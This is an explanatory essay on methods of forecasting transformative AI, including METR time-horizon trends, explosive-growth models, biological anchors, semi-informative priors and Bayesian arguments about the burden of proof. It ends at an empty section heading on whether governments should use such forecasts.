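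When a trend's slope changes, a forecaster needs to know why. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that test scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. The technology writer Naam replies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If METR is right, better models could accelerate progress further, as theories of hyperbolic growth suppose, but if spending is the main cause, progress should slow when spending slows.

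### When the measure and the goal separate

METR's trend could continue while AI improves more slowly at the work that matters. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score all of METR's tasks, none involves other agents, and few penalise a single mistake. The length of task a model can complete also depends on the success rate required. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar, and Naam's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview at tasks of about four hours for 80% success, compared with at least 16 hours for 50%.

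Naam compares the trend with data from inside two AI companies. He estimates that AI can do real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. The time horizons implied by the models' general test scores are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the field can be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would still leave the implied horizons three or four times as long.

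A constant gap would only delay the forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 15 months at 89 days each or 2.7 years at 196 days each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts.

OpenAI's figures for longer tasks fit this less well. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better in October on the longer tasks than in March on tasks half as long, so the length they could handle at a 23% success rate had more than doubled in seven months, which is at least close to METR's 196-day trend. But these are OpenAI's own estimates, and its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave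 to AI. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

Other measures of research ability have given less impressive results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. The best models achieved gains of 1 to 1.5%. METR estimated that no model was cheaper than human researchers for budgets above $3,300, and that some were not cheaper at any budget.

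Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI capability has equal units. On a thermometer, a rise of one degree always means the same amount of warming, but test scores can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. On this view, a straight line on METR's chart does not establish that capability is growing exponentially. It can still be a useful forecast of how the next models will do on METR's tasks.

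### Trends that people work to continue

Moore's law lasted partly because the chip industry planned around it. In 1992 American chipmakers began drawing up a shared roadmap of what each new generation of chips would require and when, and companies in Europe and Asia later joined them. A supplier could spend years developing equipment for chips that nobody could yet make, because its customers were working to the same schedule. Chipmakers also had a reason to keep up, because they expected their rivals to be on time. The $1,000 genome target similarly helped to bring down sequencing costs.

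*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a hindcast in which researchers fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and all the counts from the next four years fell within the predicted range. The result is partly evidence that the industry could keep to a plan. Keeping to it also took more and more work. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling chip density required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

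The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to outdo each other's time horizons on METR's chart, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of continuing the trend. This spending makes the trend more likely to continue, but also more likely to break if investors stop paying. Extra transistors on a chip were useful in themselves, whereas a company can raise a model's time horizon by training it on tasks like METR's without improving the model's other work as much.

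### From a trend to a transformation

In its first post on time horizons, METR wrote that it was unclear how rapid growth in capabilities corresponded to real-world impact. To turn its chart into a date for transformation, a forecaster has to decide what time horizon would be enough. Starting from Opus 4.5, models would reach tasks of one working month in early 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and in mid-2028 if it doubles every 196 days. They would reach tasks of one working year at the end of 2027 or in mid-2030. People who agree on the trend but choose different lengths may be only a year or two apart. But someone who thinks that tasks with automatic scoring leave out the most important part of research will not accept any of these dates.

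Such a forecast combines a trend with a threshold, like Karnofsky's pot of water. His real-life example is Covid. In January 2020, someone who knew how fast cases were growing, how many hospital beds there were and roughly how many patients would need one could work out when hospitals would fill up.

Solar power had a known threshold too, the price of electricity from other sources. Farmer and Lafond consider a rival that costs a third as much as solar and is not getting cheaper. If the cost of solar fell by 10% a year, the two would cost the same after about 11 years. That date depends on the rival's price as well as on solar's price trend. Solar modules became more than 2,000 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, yet solar power supplied less than 1% of the world's electricity in 2013. It supplied about 7% in 2024, once it could compete with coal and gas in many places. No market price serves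 as the threshold for AI, so a forecaster who names a threshold is relying on a theory of what limits research and economic growth.

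## Models that derive transformation from theory

Some theorists forecast transformation by arguing that growth feeds on itself until it becomes explosive. Others start from how much computing a brain does, or just from how long researchers have tried and failed to build AGI.

### Growth that reaches infinity

An economy that grows by the same percentage every year doubles at regular intervals and never becomes infinite. The result is different if the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. Let y be the size of the economy, or of a population, and suppose that

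dy/dt = a·y^(1+b),

where a and b are positive constants. The growth rate is then a·y^b, which increases with y. Moving the y terms to one side and integrating gives

y^(−b) = y₀^(−b) − a·b·t,

where y₀ is the size at the start. The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(a·b·y₀^b), and y^(−b) can be zero only if y is infinite. Since a·y₀^b is the starting growth rate, g, infinity is 1/(b·g) years away. If b is 1 and growth starts at 2% a year, that is 50 years.

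Each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before, or half as long if b is 1. In this example the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a specialist in self-regulating systems at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot applied this equation to the world's population in the journal *Science*. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their population growth. But people can communicate and cooperate, so the three reasoned that a larger human population might be better at overcoming natural limits and grow faster. They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. In the best fit, b was about 1, which made the population at any date very nearly 179 billion divided by the number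 of years left until late 2026. They gave the date of infinite population as Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

According to their hindcast, Charlemagne could have used the evidence available at the time to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They claimed that their own prediction was accurate to within about ten years.

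The formula predicted population well for three decades. Nautilus reports that the economist Javier Birchenall found it beat conventional demographic projections, which repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. The actual population began to fall behind the formula around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The formula gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts the actual population at around 8.3 billion.

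The population growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, within a few years of the paper. "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science. The forecast required people to keep having more children as countries became richer, but they had fewer. The total population still kept up with the formula for about 25 years after the peak, so someone who checked only the total would have missed the change that the growth rate showed much earlier.

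The hindcast was also less impressive than it sounds, because the three used data that began only 2,000 years ago, which left out an earlier period when the pattern had failed. Birchenall points out that someone in 200 BCE who extended the Neolithic trend would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

It is hard to say how seriously von Foerster meant the forecast. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character when he defended the paper. The forecast applied only if the population kept growing as it had for two millennia, and the paper recommended roughly halving the birth rate. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

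### World output since 10,000 BCE

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) applies a similar equation to the value of everything the world produces. Output might keep accelerating even when population does not, because a richer world can spend more on innovation. His data run from 10,000 BCE, when he assumes four million people each lived on $400 a year, to 2019. He adds random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention can shift the path for centuries, and runs thousands of simulated histories. Growth explodes by 3000 BCE in one of them and still has not exploded by 5000 CE in others.

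With actual 2019 output as the starting point, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The chance that output would never become infinite was 1 in 10⁶⁹. These figures account for the shocks and the uncertainty in fitting the equation, but they depend on the equation being right. Von Foerster's narrow margin of error likewise depended on his equation being right.

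Roodman tested the equation by fitting it only to data up to a given date and comparing its range of forecasts with the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90% of the simulated values, while all four observations since 1990 were low relative to the simulations. The equation therefore underestimated growth during nineteenth-century industrialisation and has overestimated it recently. Roodman's central curve, with a b of a little over one-half, implies growth of 8 to 9% a year by 2026, but the world economy has been growing at about 3%.

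The early data are also weak. Roodman quotes two historians whose population figures he calls widely used: "we haven’t just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so output before then was roughly proportional to population. Much of the evidence for accelerating output is therefore the same evidence that led von Foerster to expect an infinite population.

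*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* examines the hypothesis that the growth rate was roughly proportional to output until the twentieth century, which means that b was about 1. Roodman commented that b need not be exactly 1, since any positive value leads to infinity. A rival reading is that history consists of a few long periods of fairly steady growth, separated by jumps such as the adoption of farming and industry. On that reading, another jump is possible, but the growth curve can't be used to predict when it would happen.

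Roodman takes the infinity his model projects for 2047 as a sign that something the model leaves out will eventually matter, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, output exploded and then collapsed. He concludes that the long-run path is unstable and could lead to a boom, a collapse or a mix of both.

### When machines do the research

Tom Davidson, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, suggests why growth stopped accelerating and might accelerate again. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he describes a loop in which more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. Higher output stopped leading to more people when richer families began having fewer children. Growth theories that include this loop therefore do not predict an acceleration since 1880, so the slow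 growth of recent decades is not evidence against them.

AI could restore the feedback loop between output and new ideas if people can use output to buy machines that think. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) assesses how likely it is that world output will grow by more than 30% a year by 2100. At 30%, output doubles in under three years.

The economist Charles Jones proposed a standard equation for research in 1995:

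dA/dt = δ·L·A^φ.

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Earlier discoveries make new ones easier if φ is positive and harder if it is negative. Estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who also measured the growing research effort needed to sustain Moore's law, imply a φ of about −2 for the American economy. If people do the research and their number grows at rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at n/(1 − φ), so the supply of researchers limits the pace.

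Now suppose that machines, K, do all the work in factories and laboratories. Output is A·K, and a share s of it goes into building more machines:

dK/dt = s·A·K and dA/dt = δ·K·A^φ.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dK/dA = (s/δ)·A^(1−φ), so in the long run K is proportional to A^(2−φ). Substituting this into the second equation makes dA/dt proportional to A², which is the explosive equation with b equal to 1. The exponent doesn't depend on φ, so the explosion can happen even if ideas become much harder to find, because the machines looking for them multiply fast enough to compensate.

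The result assumes that machines replace every worker and that no other input is scarce. If land or energy is fixed, output becomes A·K^α, with α below 1, and the same steps lead to explosive growth only if α + φ(1 − α) is greater than zero. If φ is −2, α has to exceed two-thirds, so growth would not explode if the fixed resource accounted for more than a third of income.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023. They found explosive growth plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but thought high confidence was unwarranted. Regulation and physical bottlenecks were among their main uncertainties.

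Jones himself emphasises bottlenecks, which he calls weak links. Suppose a share s of spending goes on tasks that AI can do, and the economy needs both these tasks and the remaining ones. In a common formula, output relative to today is 1/(s/x + (1 − s)), where x is the factor by which AI raises productivity in the tasks it can do. Even if x is infinite, output rises only to 1/(1 − s) times today's level. Perfectly automating 2% of the economy would add about 2% to output, automating half would double it, and a tenfold rise would require automating at least 90%.

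In a recent working paper, Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted a weak-links model to the history of American automation. In its projections, growth accelerates, but output is only about 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19% higher by 2060. Believers in explosive growth can reply that past automation always left people some tasks, whereas AGI combined with capable robots would leave almost none. The formula is consistent with both views, because it gives small gains as long as a substantial share of tasks needs people and enormous gains as that share approaches zero.

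The philosopher David Thorstad criticises Good's older argument, in which machines design ever better machines. He argues that it requires fast growth to last through many rounds of improvement, while ideas get harder to find and bottlenecks and physical limits hinder growth. He adds that a large increase in computing power often improves a system's abilities only modestly.

Thorstad's objection about ideas is strongest against an explosion in software alone. If the stock of chips is fixed, better software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to A. The research equation becomes dA/dt = δ·A^(1+φ), which produces an explosion only if φ is positive. Published estimates of φ for different kinds of software include both positive and negative values.

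AI systems doing research would also need chips to run their experiments. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI laboratories to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. In one version of their model, extra researchers could do so easily, but in another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they could hardly do so at all. The first result would allow a software explosion and the second would probably prevent one, but four laboratories provide too little data to choose between them.

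### Biological anchors

These growth models describe what might follow once machines can do research, but most don't give a date for such machines. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to derive one from biology. Her report was the main one behind Karnofsky's forecast, and the one Luu criticised.

Cotra first estimated how much computing the brain does, with a central figure of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. She then used several biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how many operations it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods. Next she estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce that number. Finally she projected the largest training run anyone could afford each year and found when it would be big enough.

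The anchors span about 17 orders of magnitude. The lowest is the number of operations a brain performs while learning to be an adult. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that is roughly 10²⁴. The highest is the number performed by all nervous systems combined during evolution, about 10⁴¹. For the anchors in between, Cotra used the behaviour of existing AI to estimate how much training neural networks of about the brain's size would need. She weighted the anchors and combined them into a probability for each year, which reached 50% around 2050.

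By 2022 she had brought her own median forward to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander judges the premises impressively correct but the conclusion twenty years too late. That verdict is partly a forecast, because nobody has yet built the AI in question and Alexander is comparing Cotra's date with the earlier dates that people now expect.

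The most problematic premise was the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that, for language models, the requirement had been halving about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every eight months reduces the requirement about 33,000-fold, compared with 16-fold for halving every two and a half years.

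As a simplified example, suppose that training a transformative AI takes a billion times as much computing as the largest run of 2020, and that the largest affordable run doubles every year. With the same biological estimate, training becomes affordable after about 21 years, in 2041, if algorithmic progress is slower, and after 12 years, in 2032, if it is faster.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, objected in 2021 that the amount of computing the brain uses is a poor guide to how much AI will need, because engineers solve problems differently from evolution. Karnofsky replied that he used the method to set bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it. He reasoned that transformative AI is likely this century if even very wasteful methods of building it would become affordable in that time.

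The reply is reasonable, but it gives up much of the method's apparent precision. The lower bound has already proved uninformative. By 2024 a company had trained a model with about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, thirty times the unadjusted estimate for a human lifetime, and the model was not transformative. Cotra allowed for this by assuming that AI would learn less efficiently than people, but the size of that adjustment was a judgement. The upper bound assumes that enough computing with roughly known methods will eventually produce transformative AI, which is what sceptics mainly doubt.

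Later forecasters have kept the method's projection of computing power. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* notes that Kokotajlo praised Cotra's model but replaced the biological estimates with his own estimate of how much computing power AGI would need. The resulting forecast still depends on one person's guess at that threshold, although the projection of computing power has been fairly accurate.

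### Starting from failure

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, avoids estimating what AGI requires. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort has gone into it and that nobody has built AGI.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a classical answer to such problems. It treats every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and begins by assuming that all values of that chance are equally likely. This makes the probability of success in the first year one-half. Someone applying the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

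Davidson therefore starts with a much lower chance, 1 in 300 in his central case. He reasons as if he had already seen 300 trials with one success. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year falls to 1/(n + 300), so the chance of another failure is (n + 299)/(n + 300). For the year after that it is (n + 300)/(n + 301). When these fractions are multiplied together for m years, each top cancels the bottom of the one before, which leaves (n + 299)/(n + m + 299). The chance of at least one success in the next m years is therefore

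1 − (n + 299)/(n + m + 299).

By 2026, people had tried and failed to build AGI for 70 years. The chance of AGI within the following ten years is then 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%. Those failures have lowered the annual chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, because someone who began by expecting the work to take centuries should not be much discouraged by 70 years without success.

The first-year chance matters much more. To estimate it, Davidson used four reference classes, including ambitious technologies that scientific fields have tried to build and famous mathematical conjectures. He considers all four arguments weak and regards anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 as reasonable. The table applies his formula to the ten years after 2026, with different starting dates for serious work on AGI. These include 2000, by which time a very large project could afford a computer as powerful as the brain,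 and about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols.

| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1650 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 2.3% | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.1% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1 in 300 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The highest figure is about 16 times the lowest. The starting date makes little difference if the first-year chance is very low, because extra years of failure barely change an estimate that is already low. Counting from 1650 also gives the early failures too much weight, since a year of seventeenth-century philosophy contributed far less than a year of modern research.

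The definition of a trial matters too. If each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research counts as a trial, a faster-growing field has more trials per year. Writing in 2021, Davidson estimated a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when he counted years, 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted the computing used to train the largest models. He combined these approaches, weighting them by intuition, and got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

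One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, objected that no clear event counts as a "first trial" and called the approach "useless". Davidson accepts that research does not consist of independent attempts with a constant chance of success. He compared his results with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Those models gave much lower chances in the early years, but within a few decades their annual chances were within a factor of two of his.

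A more serious limitation is that the method deliberately ignores how close existing systems are to AGI, so its result is a starting point that other evidence should change. Suppose someone thinks that AI as capable as today's is 20 times as likely to exist if AGI is less than ten years away than if it is further off. The odds of AGI within ten years then rise from about 0.027 to 0.54, and the probability from 2.6% to 35%. If the factor is five, the probability rises to only 12%. People disagree mostly about this factor, which the formula doesn't provide.

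### The AI Futures Project's curve

The timelines model that the AI Futures Project published with *AI 2027* uses the kind of evidence that Davidson left out. In one version, the forecasters took METR's time horizons for existing models, estimated the horizon an AI would need to match the best human programmers at all their work, and projected when models would reach it. They also allowed for AI speeding up AI research. Because they were unsure of the inputs, they ran many simulations with different values.

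The projection depended on the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. This is von Foerster's equation again, with a b of about 0.15. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, k doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9^k) months, which never exceeds 45 months however many doublings are needed.

| Doublings still needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
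|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | 90 months | 40 months |
| 30 | 135 months | 43 months |

Going from 20 to 30 doublings puts today's models about a thousand times further from the goal. This adds almost four years to the forecast if the doubling time is constant, but less than four months on the accelerating curve. In June 2025 titotal, a physicist who blogs under that name, made this one of the main points of a long critique. Even an absurdly short starting time horizon barely delayed the date, so METR's measurements had little effect on the forecast. The critique also argued that the forecasters had not justified the curve well enough, and that other curves fitted the past data about as well but gave very different dates.

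Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms but defended the assumption that the doublings get shorter. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, but going from a one-minute task to a two-minute one may require several. An AI that could do everything people do would also have no limit on the length of its tasks, so its time horizon would have to become infinite at some point. These are good reasons to expect the doublings to get shorter eventually, but they do not show that the shortening has begun or that 10% is the right amount, and the forecast date depends on both.

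In December 2025 the group published a new model, which put fully automated coding about three years later than the old one had. This was mainly because the forecasters had become more cautious about how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding.

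## What standards such forecasts should meet

Every method of forecasting transformation leaves a lot of room for doubt, so readers have to decide how much evidence to demand. Many people feel that such a dramatic claim needs much stronger evidence than an ordinary one. Others reply that a forecast of no transformation needs evidence too.

### Extraordinary claims and prior odds

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives it a precise form:

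odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. An extraordinary claim has very low odds before the evidence is considered (its prior odds), and extraordinary evidence has a very high likelihood ratio.

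Suppose two people agree that recent progress in AI is seven times as likely if transformative AI will arrive by 2060 as if it won't. One starts with a 13% probability that it will and ends up at 51%. The other starts at 0.1% and ends up at 0.7%. The difference between their conclusions comes entirely from their priors.

People with similar priors can still disagree about the likelihood ratio, as users of Davidson's formula do. But someone who calls transformation an extraordinary claim is giving it a low prior, and has to explain where that prior comes from.

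### How strange would a transformation be?

In his 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky tries to work out why transformation this century sounds too wild to believe, which was his own first reaction. When a founder says their start-up will be the next Google, listeners can doubt it without finding a flaw in the business plan, because they know that very few start-ups become that successful. Karnofsky looks for similar comparisons that make transformation seem unlikely before anyone examines the details of AI.

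The hardest comparison is with other centuries. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, there will be tens of millions of centuries, and only one can be the most important. Karnofsky nevertheless puts the chance that this is the "most important century", in one sense or the other, at 15 to 30%, based on three steps. He gives transformative AI a two-thirds chance by 2100. If it comes, he gives at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them will soon stop being the main force in world events, and then at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them will be able to build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. The first two steps together have a probability of about a third, and all three about a sixth.

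The philosopher MacAskill (2022) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that, before considering the evidence, it is extremely unlikely that the present is the most influential time in history. He finds the evidence too weak to overcome this low initial probability.

Karnofsky replies that centuries are not interchangeable. If people are going to spread across the galaxy, they will probably start within the next 1,000 centuries or so, which gives this century about a one in 1,000 chance of being the most important for starting that expansion. He adds that the present is unusual because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history. He accepts that he still has a burden of proof even with a prior of one in 1,000.

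However, that prior doesn't apply to transformative AI itself, because many centuries could contain a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, while only one can be the most important. The table shows the likelihood ratio needed to get from each prior to Karnofsky's probability. The prior in the third row is based on two transformations, farming and industry, in about 100 centuries. The last three rows use Davidson's estimates, which are based only on how long and how hard people have tried to build AGI.

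| Claim | Prior | Karnofsky's probability | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important century, out of tens of millions | 1 in 10 million | 15–30% | 1.8 to 4.3 million |
| Most important century, out of the next 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15–30% | 180 to 430 |
| Transformative AI by 2100, from farming and industry | 2% | 67% | 98 |
| Transformative AI by 2100, from Davidson | 20% | 67% | 8 |
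| Transformative AI by 2060, from Davidson | 13% | 50% | 7 |
| Transformative AI by 2036, from Davidson | 8% | At least 10% | At least 1.3 |

Someone who starts from Davidson's estimates needs fairly modest evidence about AI to reach Karnofsky's probabilities. Reaching them from a prior based on farming and industry takes the equivalent of six or seven independent findings that each double the odds, which is demanding but not absurd. Karnofsky has therefore shown that fairly modest evidence is enough under one reasonable prior, but not that it is enough under every reasonable prior.

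Such forecasts can also be compared with recent economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and transformative AI would require a sudden break from that. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable objection, especially to forecasts for 2036 or earlier, but answers that growth accelerated over most of the preceding millennia. One reader of his essay pointed out that the world economy has doubled about three times since 1965 while its growth rate has roughly halved, and that such a slowdown seems never to have happened over three earlier doublings. Karnofsky agreed that the slowdown matters and said he would be more confident without it.

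He gives less weight to the objection that people have repeatedly overhyped AI. On his reading, expectations of human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that businesses bought for narrow tasks, so there have been fewer false alarms about human-level AI than people tend to assume.

Karnofsky also distrusts any rule that would lead people living in the most important century to conclude that they weren't living in it. But a rule that avoids this mistake may lead to others. A reader mentioned the many religious groups that expected an unseen force to sweep away their society and were all wrong. Someone who dismisses every such claim will be wrong at most once or twice in history, though being wrong then might do more harm than all the false alarms.

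### A claim that nobody can score

Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different" future. A reader objected that forecasting a date for something so vague makes little sense. A related definition requires AI to change the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But the reader noted that the world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840 and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, partly because of computers. Existing software may therefore already meet this definition.

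A third definition requires AI to make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Economists could at least measure that growth, but the definition leaves out a future in which AI gradually takes over most important decisions while growth stays at 1% a year. Karnofsky's more specific target is AI that automates all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, but he doesn't state how large the speed-up must be. The reader thought that science could become almost fully automated over many years without growth changing much.

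Karnofsky accepted that he could not simply hand his definition to superforecasters, but thought that most people could tell what he meant. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to pay attention to AI, but scoring a forecast requires a more precise definition. A vague definition can also lower the burden of proof, because the claim becomes less extraordinary as more outcomes count as fulfilling it. A forecaster could defend the claim using a loose definition, then use a strict one to explain why it matters.

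### Who has to prove what

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) use "transformationalists" to mean people who expect AGI to arrive and remake society. They think transformationalists have to argue that machines can be intelligent and that we could recognise it if they were, that the process of historical change stays much the same over long periods, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Those who call transformation inevitable have to be certain of all this. Knowledge of today's AI systems can't settle these questions, so Fisher and Severini want philosophers and historians to join the debate.

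The American historian Henry Adams relied on the last two assumptions. He extrapolated a law of acceleration from the doubling of coal output, extended it to human thought, and in 1909 expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The burden of proof that Fisher and Severini set is fair for someone who claims that transformation is inevitable, but too heavy for someone who gives it a 50% chance. That person doesn't have to show that technology will improve exponentially, because steady progress could also produce AGI eventually. They can also doubt each assumption, as long as their probability reflects those doubts.

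Sceptics make assumptions about history too. Fisher and Severini give the example of Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil who thinks that growth under competition always follows an S-curve. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, though he warned that the figure was only notional. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90%.

Bayes' theorem applies equally to proponents and sceptics. Someone who starts from Davidson's 20% prior for AGI by 2100 and concludes that the chance is only 1% needs evidence that is about 25 times as likely if AGI will not arrive by then as if it will. A sceptic can instead start from a lower prior, but then has to defend it.

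The same dispute arises over Good's intelligence explosion. According to an outline called *Summary*, one of Thorstad's objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is that sustained accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim. A commenter replied that growth has accelerated over most of history, so expecting it to do so again is not extraordinary. They are treating different periods as normal, since the last sixty years support Thorstad but the commenter has a better case over the last 12,000.

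### When the argument itself may be wrong

A model can give a precise probability and still be wrong about how the world works. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, account for this with a formula. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The model gives P(X | A), the probability of outcome X if the model is right. The reader has to supply P(A), how likely they think the model is to be right, and P(X | not A), the probability they would give X if it is wrong.

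Suppose a model forecasts a 90% chance of transformative AI by 2060. A reader thinks the model is 60% likely to be reliable, and would put the chance at 10% if it is not. The reader's overall probability should then be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, or 58%. If the reader placed the same trust in a model with a forecast of 1%, the result would be 4.6%. Doubt about a model therefore moves both high and low forecasts towards the reader's own 10% estimate.

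Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed can greatly change a tiny probability. If a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is just over one in a million. Ord and colleagues think this correction matters little for moderate probabilities, and might change 10% to 10.001%. That is right when an argument is very unlikely to be flawed, but models of AI and economic growth are much less reliable, so the correction can be large even for moderate probabilities.

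Calculations, models and background theories can all fail. One review of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results it sampled, mostly from rounding and copying. American physicists expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb they tested in 1954, to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but he didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within.

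AI forecasting has had similar failures. Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts contained a spreadsheet error, and Cotra's model assumed that algorithms would improve far more slowly than they did. A wrong theory of intelligence would be harder to notice than either of these errors, because there is no accepted theory to compare it with.

The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York used an argument of about 30 steps to estimate that the risk of a planet-destroying accident was below two in a billion a year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw in the argument would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument when the collider had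 been running for five years.

The same reasoning applies to Roodman's growth model, which gives a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that world output never becomes infinite. A reader who gives his equation a 20% chance of being right, and otherwise gives explosive growth a 10% chance, gets an overall probability of 28%. The result would still be about 28% if the model's figure were 1 in 100, so the extra precision makes almost no difference.

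A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. Suppose two models each give 90%, and the reader thinks each has a 60% chance of being sound and would estimate 10% if neither were. The chance that both are wrong is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so adding the second model raises the overall probability from 58% to 77%. This improvement disappears if the models share the same weak point. Extending METR's chart and running the AI Futures Project's model are not independent methods, because a serious flaw in METR's tasks would undermine both.

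The formula does not supply the fallback probability, so anyone who distrusts the models has to return to the dispute over priors to choose one. If the reader in the first example used a fallback of 50% instead of 10%, the answer would be 74% rather than 58%.

### Should governments use the numbers?

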